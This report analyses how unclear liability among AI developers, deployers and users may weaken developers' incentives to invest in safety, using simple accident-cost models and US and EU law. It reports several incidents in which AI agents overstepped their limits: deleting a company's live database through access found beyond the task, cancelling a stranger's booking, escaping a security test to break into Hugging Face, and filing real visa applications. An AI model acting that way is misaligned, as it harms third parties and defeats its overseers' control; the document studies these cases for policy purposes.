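# Does Unclear Liability in the AI Supply Chain Reduce Developers' Investment in Safety?

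## Who makes an AI product, and how liability gives firms a reason to spend on safety

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. When an AI system causes a loss, several firms may have contributed: one trained the underlying model, another built a product on it, and a customer used that product. Deciding which of them should pay is partly about fairness to the victim. Since the 1970s, economists have also treated it as a question of prevention, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It is much less obvious whether AI companies still have that reason when nobody can say in advance who will pay.

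### The firms behind one product

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, made by the US company Anysphere and running on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic trained. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* relays the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it hit a login credential mismatch. It then found a means of access, unrelated to the job, to the systems of PocketOS's cloud host, Railway, and used it to delete a storage volume that also held the latest backups. *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reported that PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data.

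Anthropic is the developer here, Anysphere is the deployer, and PocketOS is the user. The rental companies are PocketOS's customers, so they have a contract they can rely on. A third party, such as a motorist whose booking vanished, has no contract with any of the three. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a smaller case from Australia. A user wanted to join a full fitness class, and his agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took away another person's place. The person who lost the place is a third party. Statutes use different terms. The EU's AI Act, for example, calls the developer a "provider" and uses "deployer" for roughly what this report calls the user. Not every company fits exactly one of these four roles. Railway fits none, and OpenAI fills two because it both trains models and runs ChatGPT.

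Each firm had some means of preventing the deletion, but the motorist had none. Only Anthropic could train the model to ask before taking a destructive step, and that training would carry over to every other product built on the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that developers can handle some risks more reliably in the model than many downstream firms can with overlapping safeguards. Anysphere controlled the software around the model and could hold back dangerous commands until a person approved them, though Crane complained that its safeguards had failed. Railway could require confirmation before a deletion, and it changed its system after the incident. PocketOS chose where to keep its backups and had some control over what the agent could reach. Critics accused Crane of giving the agent too much access, and Crane replied that the agent had found the access by itself.

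Knowledge is similarly scattered. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that developers know their models' failure modes but not how customers will use the models. Users know their own business but may never hear of those failure modes. Deployers, often smaller and less technically capable than developers, adapt the model for the settings where harm occurs.

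### What a developer's safety investment consists of

Before release, developers spend on safety by removing harmful material from training data, training models to refuse dangerous requests and resist attempts to trick them, and testing for dangerous capabilities such as helping with biological weapons. After release, they filter the model's inputs and outputs and watch for malicious users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* surveys these methods and judges them useful but unreliable, so it suggests layering several.

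Safety can be expensive for AI developers. In August 2026, after one of its agents had been involved in a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened the safeguards around its own research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. The company also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Safety investment therefore includes delays as well as spending on salaries and chips.

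### The legal terms

A tort is a wrongful act or omission for which the person harmed can sue, whether or not they have a contract with the wrongdoer. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of the US Congress, describes the main types of tort.

Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it took less than reasonable care. The person suing must show that the injurer owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the law recognises the injury, and that the breach caused the injury. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company whose researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes through a hole in the test environment and damages millions of machines. In a negligence case, a court would ask whether reasonable precautions would have contained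 the worm. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Courts apply strict liability mostly to unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives.

Product liability lets a person injured by a defective product recover damages from a commercial seller without proving carelessness. Lawyers often call it strict, but van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture, with some tests that look much like negligence and wide variation between US states.

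Causation has two parts. First, the harm must be one that would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, so a surgeon who bungles an operation is not liable for the death of a patient who would have died anyway. Second, the link between the conduct and the harm must be direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm. Damages are the money the court awards. They normally equal the loss, so $3,000 of property damage brings $3,000, though courts can add punitive damages for outrageous conduct. Courts have been more reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, which is a real obstacle for a rental firm that has lost only bookings.

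Negligence is the most likely liability rule for AI developers in the United States. Ramakrishnan defends it in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* as the best foundation for suits over general-purpose models. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful.

### Care up to the last worthwhile dollar

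The standard economic model of accidents has a single injurer. In the version in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), the injurer spends x on care, and an accident that costs h happens with probability p(x). More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Society does best when x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. A strictly liable injurer pays for both, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society, spending until the last dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly a dollar.

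Some invented figures make this concrete. Suppose that an accident with an AI product costs $1 billion. If the developer spends x million dollars on care, flaws in the model leave an expected harm of 100/(1+x) million. With no care that is $100 million, a 10% chance of the billion-dollar accident. If the deployer spends y million, flaws in the way it built or runs the product leave a further 25/(1+y) million. The total cost, in millions, is

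x + 100/(1+x) + y + 25/(1+y).

Spending an extra million on developer care reduces expected harm by about 100/(1+x)² million. That reduction equals the extra spending when (1+x)² = 100, so x = 9. The same calculation for the deployer gives (1+y)² = 25, so y = 4. The developer then spends 9 million and leaves 10 million of expected harm, and the deployer spends 4 million and leaves 5 million, for a total of 28 million. If neither took any care, the total would be 125 million. The developer's ninth million is worth spending because it cuts expected harm from 11.1 million to 10 million, but a tenth would save only 0.9 million, which is less than it costs.

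Negligence can lead to the same level of care. If courts set the standard at exactly 9, a developer will spend 9, because it then owes nothing when an accident happens, whereas spending less would leave it with a combined bill of at least 19. But the victims bear the remaining 10, so a developer may release a model whose total costs exceed its value, as Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. For example, a developer whose model is worth $15 million before these costs would release it under negligence, because care costs only 9. Under strict liability, it would face a bill of 19 and withhold the model, which is better for society. A second weakness of negligence is that courts cannot hold a firm to precautions they cannot observe, and much of what happens inside a training run is hard for outsiders to see.

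### Paying only a share

Now suppose that the developer is strictly liable but bears only a share s of the loss, with the rest falling on the deployer, the user or the victim. Its own bill is x + s·100/(1+x), plus its share of whatever harm the deployer's flaws cause, which its care does not affect. An extra million of care still costs it 1 but now saves it only 100s/(1+x)². Setting these equal gives (1+x)² = 100s, or

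x = 10√s − 1.

| Developer's share of the loss | Its care ($m) | Expected harm left from model flaws ($m) | Care plus harm ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| One half | 6.1 | 14.1 | 20.2 |
| One quarter | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| One tenth | 2.2 | 31.6 | 33.8 |
| One hundredth | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A developer with a quarter share stops at 4. A fifth million would spare the world 3.3 million of expected harm, but only 0.8 million of that would come back to the firm that spent it. The damage grows slowly at first. Halving the share cuts care by about a third and raises the total cost by only 6%, whereas a developer down to a hundredth of the loss does nothing. (The exact pattern comes from the formula chosen for harm. The direction does not.)

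A clear negligence standard weakens this effect. Suppose courts require developers to spend 9 on safety, and a developer that spends less must pay a share s of the harm from its flaws. Its lowest possible total cost if it falls short, counting both safety spending and liability, is 20√s − 1. This exceeds 9 when s is above a quarter, so the developer meets the standard. If s is below a quarter, it spends only the amount shown in the table.

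Making a single firm pay would avoid the need to set shares. Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of tort law, proposed something close to this. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted to replace inquiries into fault with simple strict liability for the "cheapest cost avoider" (or "least-cost avoider"), the party that can prevent the accident most cheaply. The idea suits some accidents very well. If one confirmation prompt at Railway would have saved PocketOS's database, it makes sense to put the loss on whoever can add that prompt most cheaply. But Shavell points out that the idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone, and in the numerical example neither can. If the developer pays for everything, the deployer takes no care and the total cost is 44; if the deployer pays for everything, the total is 109. Neither figure accounts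 for contracts in which the liable firm might pay the other to take care. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the corresponding point about AI supply chains, that where several parties can each reduce the harm, a party with no exposure to liability will tend to invest too little.

### Other reasons to be careful, and the question that remains

Developers spend on safety for reasons besides lawsuits, including customer demand, reputation and regulation. Customers may pay less for a product they think is risky, and Shavell shows that if they could judge each firm's risk perfectly, liability would add nothing to the care that firms take on their behalf. But if customers know only the average risk in the market, no firm can charge more for being safer, and without liability care falls to zero. The argument also doesn't apply to the motorist or the person bumped from the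 fitness class, who were never customers of the firms involved. On regulation, OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May to show how its practices line up with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice, and said that some of them go beyond what the law requires. Some of that extra effort may come from conviction, since people at these companies do worry about what they are building.

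In the arithmetic, these motives have the same effect as a larger s. If an accident would cost the developer a quarter of the harm in lost business, it spends 4 on safety even when it is certain that no court will make it pay. The weaker these motives are, the more its safety spending depends on liability.

Developers do not know in advance what share of the loss, s, they will bear. It may be unclear how much care the law demands, how the loss will be divided, whether anyone can trace the harm to a firm's conduct, or whether any rule covers it. In the simplest case, a developer is strictly liable, cares only about average outcomes and has the money to pay. Doubt by itself does not change what this developer spends on safety, because it spends as much as it would if it were certain to bear the average share it expects. If it has a one-in-four chance of paying the whole loss and otherwise pays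 nothing, it spends 4, the same as with a certain quarter share. It also spends 4 if it is equally likely to pay nothing or half the loss.

That average can still be too low. If the developer and the deployer each expect to bear a quarter of the loss, together they plan for only half of it, and the total cost rises from 28 to 35.5 even if a court later makes them pay all of it. The question is therefore whether uncertainty about s, or about whether it will pay at all, lowers a developer's expected share. A second question is whether this uncertainty also affects spending in other ways once liability depends on negligence, firms can write contracts with each other, and the firm at fault may have less than a billion dollars.

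## Four ways liability for AI harm can be unclear, and where the law stands

A developer may be uncertain about its share of a future loss in four separate ways, and a reform can resolve one and leave the others open. The Australian fitness-class case is very small, but it raises all four.

### What happened at the gym

The user, whom the press calls Andrew, ran an agent called OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a person's accounts and the web. According to Information Age, his copy reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude, though nobody has specified which version. Andrew asked the agent to book his morning classes, and it got round the gym's limits and booked him in months ahead. He then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent found that the booking system let one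 customer cancel another's reservation, and used this to remove a stranger. The stranger therefore lost a place on the waiting list, whereas shorter reports say it was a place in the class. Andrew asked the agent to undo the removal, but it could not.

The story rests largely on Andrew's word, and many online readers were suspicious because he works for a company that sells AI products. Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency still took it seriously enough to issue advice, and noted that the user had not explicitly approved what the agent did to the other customer (ASD, 2026).

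Australian law would govern a real claim. Few people would sue over their place on a waiting list, but most of the legal questions would be the same if the list had been for surgery.

### Coverage, attribution, allocation and standard

Coverage is unclear when nobody knows whether any liability rule applies to the harm, for instance whether the law gives the stranger a claim against anybody. Attribution is unclear when the victim may never be able to trace the harm to any party's act or omission. The stranger may have noticed only that a booking had vanished. Allocation is unclear when somebody will have to pay, but nobody knows which party or in what shares. Andrew, Anthropic, the makers of OpenClaw and the firm behind the booking software could each be liable. The standard is unclear when nobody knows in advance how much care a court will require, for instance whether it will expect a careful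 developer to have trained Claude to refuse.

Attribution and allocation are easy to confuse, but one difference is who ends up bearing the loss. The victim bears it if attribution fails, while if only allocation is in doubt, one or more of the firms will bear it and the dispute is over which.

These doubts multiply. Suppose a developer puts the chance that some rule covers a given harm at c, the chance that the victim of a covered harm can trace it at a, and the part of the loss that a court would then assign to the developer at q. Under strict liability, the share it should expect to bear is

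s = c × a × q.

Even if each of the three is one half, s is only one eighth. In the invented example of the billion-dollar accident, a developer that bears an eighth of the loss spends about $2.5 million on care instead of $9 million.

Negligence adds a fourth factor, the chance that a court finds the developer's care inadequate. Unlike c, a and q, this chance depends on how much the developer spends. Doubt about the standard of care therefore needs its own analysis, and it can even increase investment in safety.

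Unclear liability differs from liability that is settled and low. If a statute gives developers a clear immunity, c is zero and everybody knows it. Section 230, the US law that protects websites from most suits over what their users post, is a familiar example of such an immunity. Doubtful coverage, such as a one-in-ten chance of having to pay, gives a developer more reason to be careful than immunity does, but less than certain liability for the whole loss. Anyone who claims that uncertainty reduces safety spending therefore has to say which certain rule they are comparing it with.

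Inability to pay is also a separate problem, and clearer law would not solve it. Even if a court has no doubt that a start-up owes $1 billion, the victims will collect only the $20 million it has.

### Coverage when nobody intended the break-in

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, targets people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. It is mostly a criminal law, though it lets some victims sue. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) summarises legal experts' doubts about applying it to AI agents, because the law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent that acts by itself.

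If the gym case had happened in the United States, it would be hard to hold anyone liable. Andrew wanted to move up the list, but as far as anyone knows he did not ask for a break-in or expect one. Anthropic was not thinking about this gym at all. The agent chose the method, but a prosecutor cannot charge it and the stranger cannot sue it. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, has warned that an agent may do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

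The Act works better against a firm that deliberately sends its agent into someone else's system. Perplexity, an AI search company, offered a shopping agent built to log in to people's Amazon accounts at their request, so intent was much less of an obstacle than it would be with Andrew's agent. In March 2026 a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction because the customers had agreed to the access but Amazon had not, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). By June the case was before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

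Weil's "no one" goes too far if it includes negligence, which requires no intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that civil courts could hold AI companies accountable under state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices. He called the common law flexible enough for new situations. But he too saw the intent requirement as a limit on hacking laws, because legislators wrote it with human perpetrators in mind (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

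How much of the gap negligence law can fill depends on the kind of loss. If an agent had removed a patient from a surgical list and the patient had died, a court would readily recognise the injury. The stranger at the gym lost neither health nor property, and courts hesitate to compensate people for anything else. Companies that suffer a break-in are often in a similar position, since much of what they lose is staff time, business and confidential information.

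The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows that it can be unclear whether the law covers a harm even when it is clear which AI company would be responsible. OpenAI's agents were taking a security test when they got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI had trained the model, was running it and had set the task, so it was the developer, deployer and user, and no other AI company could share the blame. Even so, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) finds no clear answer in the law. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reports that Ohm gave the attack as a concrete example of the gaps that agents expose in the laws against cyberattacks. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the incident, which Axios reads as a sign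 that they may try to use consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime law.

### Attribution when the victim cannot see what happened

The public knows about the gym because Andrew told a journalist. The stranger had no way of finding out that an AI agent was involved, let alone which model it ran on. Victims of larger incidents have depended on similar luck. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the recent break-ins came to light only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators, and the companies the firms' agents had breached. California has a mandatory reporting law for AI incidents, but officials there said the Hugging Face attack did not meet its threshold.

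Even a victim who knows that AI was involved may not be able to tell whose conduct caused the harm. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, which is one whose trained parameters the developer has published. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, usually to suit it to a particular job, and it can unintentionally weaken the developer's safeguards. Suppose a small firm fine-tunes such a model for customer service, and the resulting agent leaks people's medical records. The victims have to show that the leak would not have happened without some defendant's carelessness. The developer argues that the model it released would have refused to hand over the records, while the firm argues that the weakness must have been there from the start because its training data had nothing to do with privacy. Comparing the two versions might settle the matter, if the firm kept its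 version and the model behaves consistently. If the comparison doesn't settle it, a judge may find neither defendant's carelessness proven, leaving the victims with no compensation.

Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes the work of three Harvard scholars who compare AI systems with dogs, foxes and wolves according to how dangerous they are and whether anyone owns them. They class an open model that thousands of developers have copied and modified as a fox. No single organisation maintains or deploys every version, so responsibility is diffuse. The model's creator could still be liable for deliberately sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness.

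Liability is even harder to assign when AI agents work in chains. Jordi Weinstock, one of the three scholars, describes a person who gives a task to an agent, which divides it among thousands of subagents. Afterwards no human can easily reconstruct which decision led to which result. The subagents may come from different vendors, and one company's agent may be dealing with another's. Good logs would turn much of this into a problem of allocation, because a court could see which agent did the damage and would only have to decide which of the known firms should pay. PYMNTS, drawing on an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, says that such cases have not fully arrived but expects courts to face them soon.

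Opacity doesn't always protect the defendant. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the circumstances alone, without the underlying data. She is surely right about the car, which bystanders can see and identify by its number plate. An AI agent that cancels a booking through an ordinary customer account leaves much less evidence.

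### Allocation between user, deployer and developer

It is unclear who should pay for the stranger's lost place. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that the user's goal was the trigger, the AI's autonomy was the accelerant, and the booking system's broken authorisation was the vulnerability. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, said that any similar software could have done the same. The user, Andrew, had set OpenClaw up for himself, so he was arguably also its deployer. Kay's description of the causes seems right, but a court could not use it to work out each party's percentage of the liability.

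A few cases have tested how far up the supply chain liability extends. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, the defendant was the deployer. A chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow that. The airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. The airline therefore could not avoid liability by blaming its own software. The tribunal did not decide whether Air Canada could recover some of the loss from the company that supplied the software, because Moffatt sued only the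 airline. The decision does not bind other courts.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a deployer's liability. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants, so it is the deployer and the employers are its users. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success, and he sued the company for discrimination based on race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let much of the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claims to proceed for other applicants as well. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated, but they open the way to direct liability for a vendor that makes no hiring decisions under its own name.

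*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closest to the developer's position. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose founders had earlier built language models at Google. She sued the company, the founders and Google. Her claim against Google relied on the rule on component parts. Under that rule, a company that supplies a part for someone else's product can be liable for harm from the product only if the part itself was defective, or if the company was substantially involved in building the part into the product and so helped cause the product's defect. Garcia alleged that Google was substantially involved in building its language-model technology into the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled that this allegation was enough for the claim to proceed, and that the app counted as a product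 where her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations.

In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury considered Google's role and no appeals court reviewed the component theory. Even a final judgment against Google might have given other developers little guidance, because Google's ties to Character Technologies were unusually close. A company that sells access to its model to thousands of businesses, most of which it has never spoken to, is much less involved in building their products.

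### The standard of care in training a model

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents define how careful a frontier AI company has to be. By contrast, courts have more than a century of cases on careful driving. A court might treat the computing power that OpenAI now devotes to monitoring as the level any careful firm would reach, or as more than the law could require of a smaller rival.

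Some disputes would be about the design of the tests. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. If the applications had caused real harm, a plaintiff could reasonably have argued that a careful developer would have cut the model off from live government sites. Anthropic could reasonably have replied that testing on the open web is how developers find such behaviour before customers do.

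Official guidance has started to appear. In October 2026 three US government bodies, the standards institute NIST, the cyber-security agency CISA and the National Security Agency, issued voluntary advice on how developers can plan for things going wrong while they train advanced AI, and what to do when that happens. A court may treat such guidance as evidence of what careful firms do, but does not have to. A plan for responding to an incident also does not settle how hard a developer should have worked to prevent it.

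Changing standards also make it harder for developers to predict what a court will consider reasonable. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that precautions that seem adequate now may look careless once the industry settles on firmer standards. Courts are supposed to judge a defendant's conduct by what was reasonable at the time, but a jury in 2030 may find it difficult to ignore what developers have learned since 2026.

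Andrew's case has the same problem for both developers and users. Steinberger said that the latest models from the leading labs will usually refuse to do this kind of thing. If so, a victim's lawyer could argue that refusal is now the norm and that a model that doesn't refuse is substandard. A developer's lawyer could point to the word "usually", or say that the model was older and met the norms of its time. For users, ASD recommends keeping agents to low-risk tasks and having a person review and approve their actions, but most people would have thought that booking a gym class was low-risk.

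Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas concludes that relying on existing tort law would be premature because AI norms are new. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, disputes this. Their disagreement matters for incentives as well as fairness, because a developer has to decide how much to spend on safety before any court has ruled.

### What Europe and California have settled

The most settled new law is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which replaces one from 1985. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Earlier products stay under the old rules, though one that is substantially modified can count as new. Axios expects the directive to make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

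It settles one doubt about coverage by counting software as a product, whether it comes on a disc or runs in the cloud. As elsewhere in product liability, the victim must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between the two, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts may consider the product's ability to keep learning after release.

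If a manufacturer builds in a defective component that makes its product defective, the victim may sue either the manufacturer or the component's maker. Components can be intangible, so a language model inside a medical app should qualify. Suppose a defect in the model leads the app to recommend the wrong dose, and a patient suffers €1 million of harm. The directive makes the developer and the app company jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect the full amount from either without working out each company's share.

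The directive leaves the final split between the companies to national law on contributions and, within limits, to their contracts. A developer can also avoid liability entirely by showing that the defect came from the app's design or the app company's instructions. So the patient no longer has to work out how liability is divided, but the developer, whose spending is what matters for safety, may know little more than before about its final share.

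Victims also get help with proof. A court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence the court ordered it to produce, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a victim proves a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely. Defendants may rebut all of these presumptions. The presumptions should help people whose claims would otherwise fail because nobody can explain what went on inside a model, but they help less when the victim does not know which product was involved.

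A similar uncertainty about the standard also remains, because judges will have to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect from an AI agent. A developer is also not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed this defence. Developers will probably raise this defence whenever a model does something that no existing test would have caught.

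The directive covers only death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Losing a place on a waiting list does not qualify. Only individuals can claim, and property or data that they use for professional purposes is excluded, so PocketOS, as a business, would have no claim for its production database. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity, which could well protect the makers of OpenClaw.

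California has settled a narrower point with AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Nobody who built, altered or used an AI system can now defend against a lawsuit there by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously, so Air Canada's argument about its chatbot is no longer available in California. A defendant may still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was more at fault. If Andrew's gym had been in Los Angeles, Anthropic could not have used Claude's autonomy as a defence, but it could still have blamed Andrew, OpenClaw and the booking software.

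### The liability directive that Europe withdrew

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover suits based on fault. It would have created no new duty of care and left each country's negligence rules in place, but it would have made claims easier to prove in two ways. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage. Once a victim had shown that a defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage, the court could also have presumed that the breach led to the AI's harmful output. The victim would still have had to show that the output caused the loss.

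The proposed AI Liability Directive would have applied more widely than the Product Liability Directive, because it would have covered any damage that national fault law recognises and let businesses claim as well as individuals. It mainly addressed attribution. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

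The agent incidents of 2026 have revived the argument. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, said that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, see gaps in the law that leave people and European businesses without full protection when AI companies' experiments go wrong. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough for autonomous agents. However, the Act works through obligations and fines. A fine may make a developer more careful, but it does not compensate the company whose systems an agent has broken into.

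The members of parliament have a strong point about experiments. An unreleased model is not on the market, so the Product Liability Directive would not normally apply to it, and a company such as Hugging Face could not claim under it anyway. Reviving the 2022 text would fix only part of this. Its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, a legal category that depends on what a system is for, and a research model in a cyber-security test would not clearly qualify. The presumption also covered other systems, but only where a court found that proof would be excessively difficult. A European victim would still have had to establish what a careful developer should have done.

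### Lawsuits instead of new rules in the United States

The US administration prefers liability to regulation, at least in its statements since September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September 2026 that the surest route to safe AI is to make its creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). A few days later he said the government would not become a "liability shield" for the labs. He also called the Hugging Face attack the responsibility of OpenAI's management (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, likewise argues that existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.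 On 9 October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm.

Bessent's reasoning fits the standard accident model as long as developers expect to bear a large enough share of the loss. The lawyers doubt that current law gives them that expectation. Eastland reports that legal experts think existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough, and that few precedents establish who is liable for damage done by rogue agents. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they instruct the models to do. Although Ohm is confident in the common law, he asked Congress to go further and impose strict liability. Several bills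 on developers' liability are now in circulation.

The administration's National Policy Framework for AI, published on 20 March 2026, adds to the doubt. It advises against letting states make developers pay when somebody else uses their models unlawfully, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. The Fulcrum adds that the framework also urges Congress to avoid open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits. These recommendations are not law. If legislators adopted the first, developers' liability would be clear and low when a criminal misuses a model. Its effect would be much less clear for Andrew, who made a lawful request and got an unlawful result.

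The position may have shifted again in November. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from a software company's news page, says the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. If that is accurate, companies that report incidents could expect lighter penalties from regulators, but their victims could still sue.

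## When nobody knows how much care the law requires

In a US negligence case, a jury ordinarily decides after the accident what care was reasonable. As the legal-affairs site Lawfare explains, a legislature can set the standard in advance for well-defined situations, so that breaking a traffic law, for example, proves carelessness. No single federal standard does this for AI. Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, expects jurisdictions to take inconsistent approaches.

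It would be natural to expect this uncertainty to make firms careless. In fact it can also make them spend too much.

### Why a vague standard pulls both ways

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, use the example of a railroad whose engines throw sparks into neighbouring fields. The railroad can spend more on spark arresters but does not know how much a court will consider enough.

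Suppose a firm spends x on care, which leaves an expected harm of L(x). Let q(x) be the chance that it has to pay if an accident happens. This chance falls as care rises, because a more careful firm is more likely to clear whatever bar the court sets. The firm chooses x to minimise

x + q(x)L(x).

At the level of care that is best for society, one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. The firm saves only q of that dollar, because there is a chance of 1 − q that it would not have paid for the harm anyway. This gives it a reason to take too little care. But the extra dollar also lowers its chance of being held liable. If q′ is the rate at which q changes with care (a negative number), this second effect saves the firm −q′L, because a firm that isn't held liable avoids the whole bill. The firm has an incentive to take too little care if 1 − q exceeds −q′L, and too much if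 −q′L is larger.

The first temptation is familiar from the economics of crime, where a thief who expects to escape half the time discounts the punishment by half. Calfee and Craswell point out that older models of deterrence typically left out the second temptation. In those models, the odds of punishment depended on how hard the authorities looked but not on how badly the offender behaved.

### The developer's numbers

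In the invented example, the developer's best level of care costs $9 million and leaves $10 million of expected harm from flaws in its model. Under the example's liability rule, a developer whose care falls short must pay for all of that harm.

If the required care is equally likely to be anywhere from 8 to 10, a developer that spends 9 on care has an even chance of losing in court, and its expected bill is 14. If it spends 10, it cannot lose and its bill is 10, so it spends 10. This wastes only 0.1, since care and harm total 19.1 instead of 19.

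Now suppose that the required care could lie anywhere from $0 to $18 million. A developer that spends $9 million still has an even chance of losing, but spending another million lowers that chance by only 1/18, or about 5.6 percentage points. At the margin, each extra million saves the developer about $0.56 million by lowering its chance of losing, plus $0.5 million, which is half of the harm prevented. These savings slightly exceed the cost, so the developer spends about $9.3 million.

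If victims can never trace half of the accidents to the developer, and the required care could be anywhere from 0 to 18, both gains from care halve. An extra million spent on care then saves the developer only about $0.53 million, so it cuts its care to about 6.3, and the total of care and harm rises to 20. The figures are the same for a developer that expects to split the bill equally with another firm. But even with half of the accidents untraced, the developer still spends 10 if the required care lies between 8 and 10. Its best alternative is to ignore the standard, spend 6.1 on care and expect to pay 7.1 in damages, for a total of 13.2.

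So a vague standard does not necessarily reduce care by itself, but a low chance that accidents are traced to the developer can. A clear standard guards against this because the developer can see how much spending would end its exposure to liability, which is also the main attraction of a safe harbour. But in the narrow range from 8 to 10, once victims can trace fewer than about 30% of accidents, the developer does better to ignore the standard, and its care drops from 10 to about 4.5.

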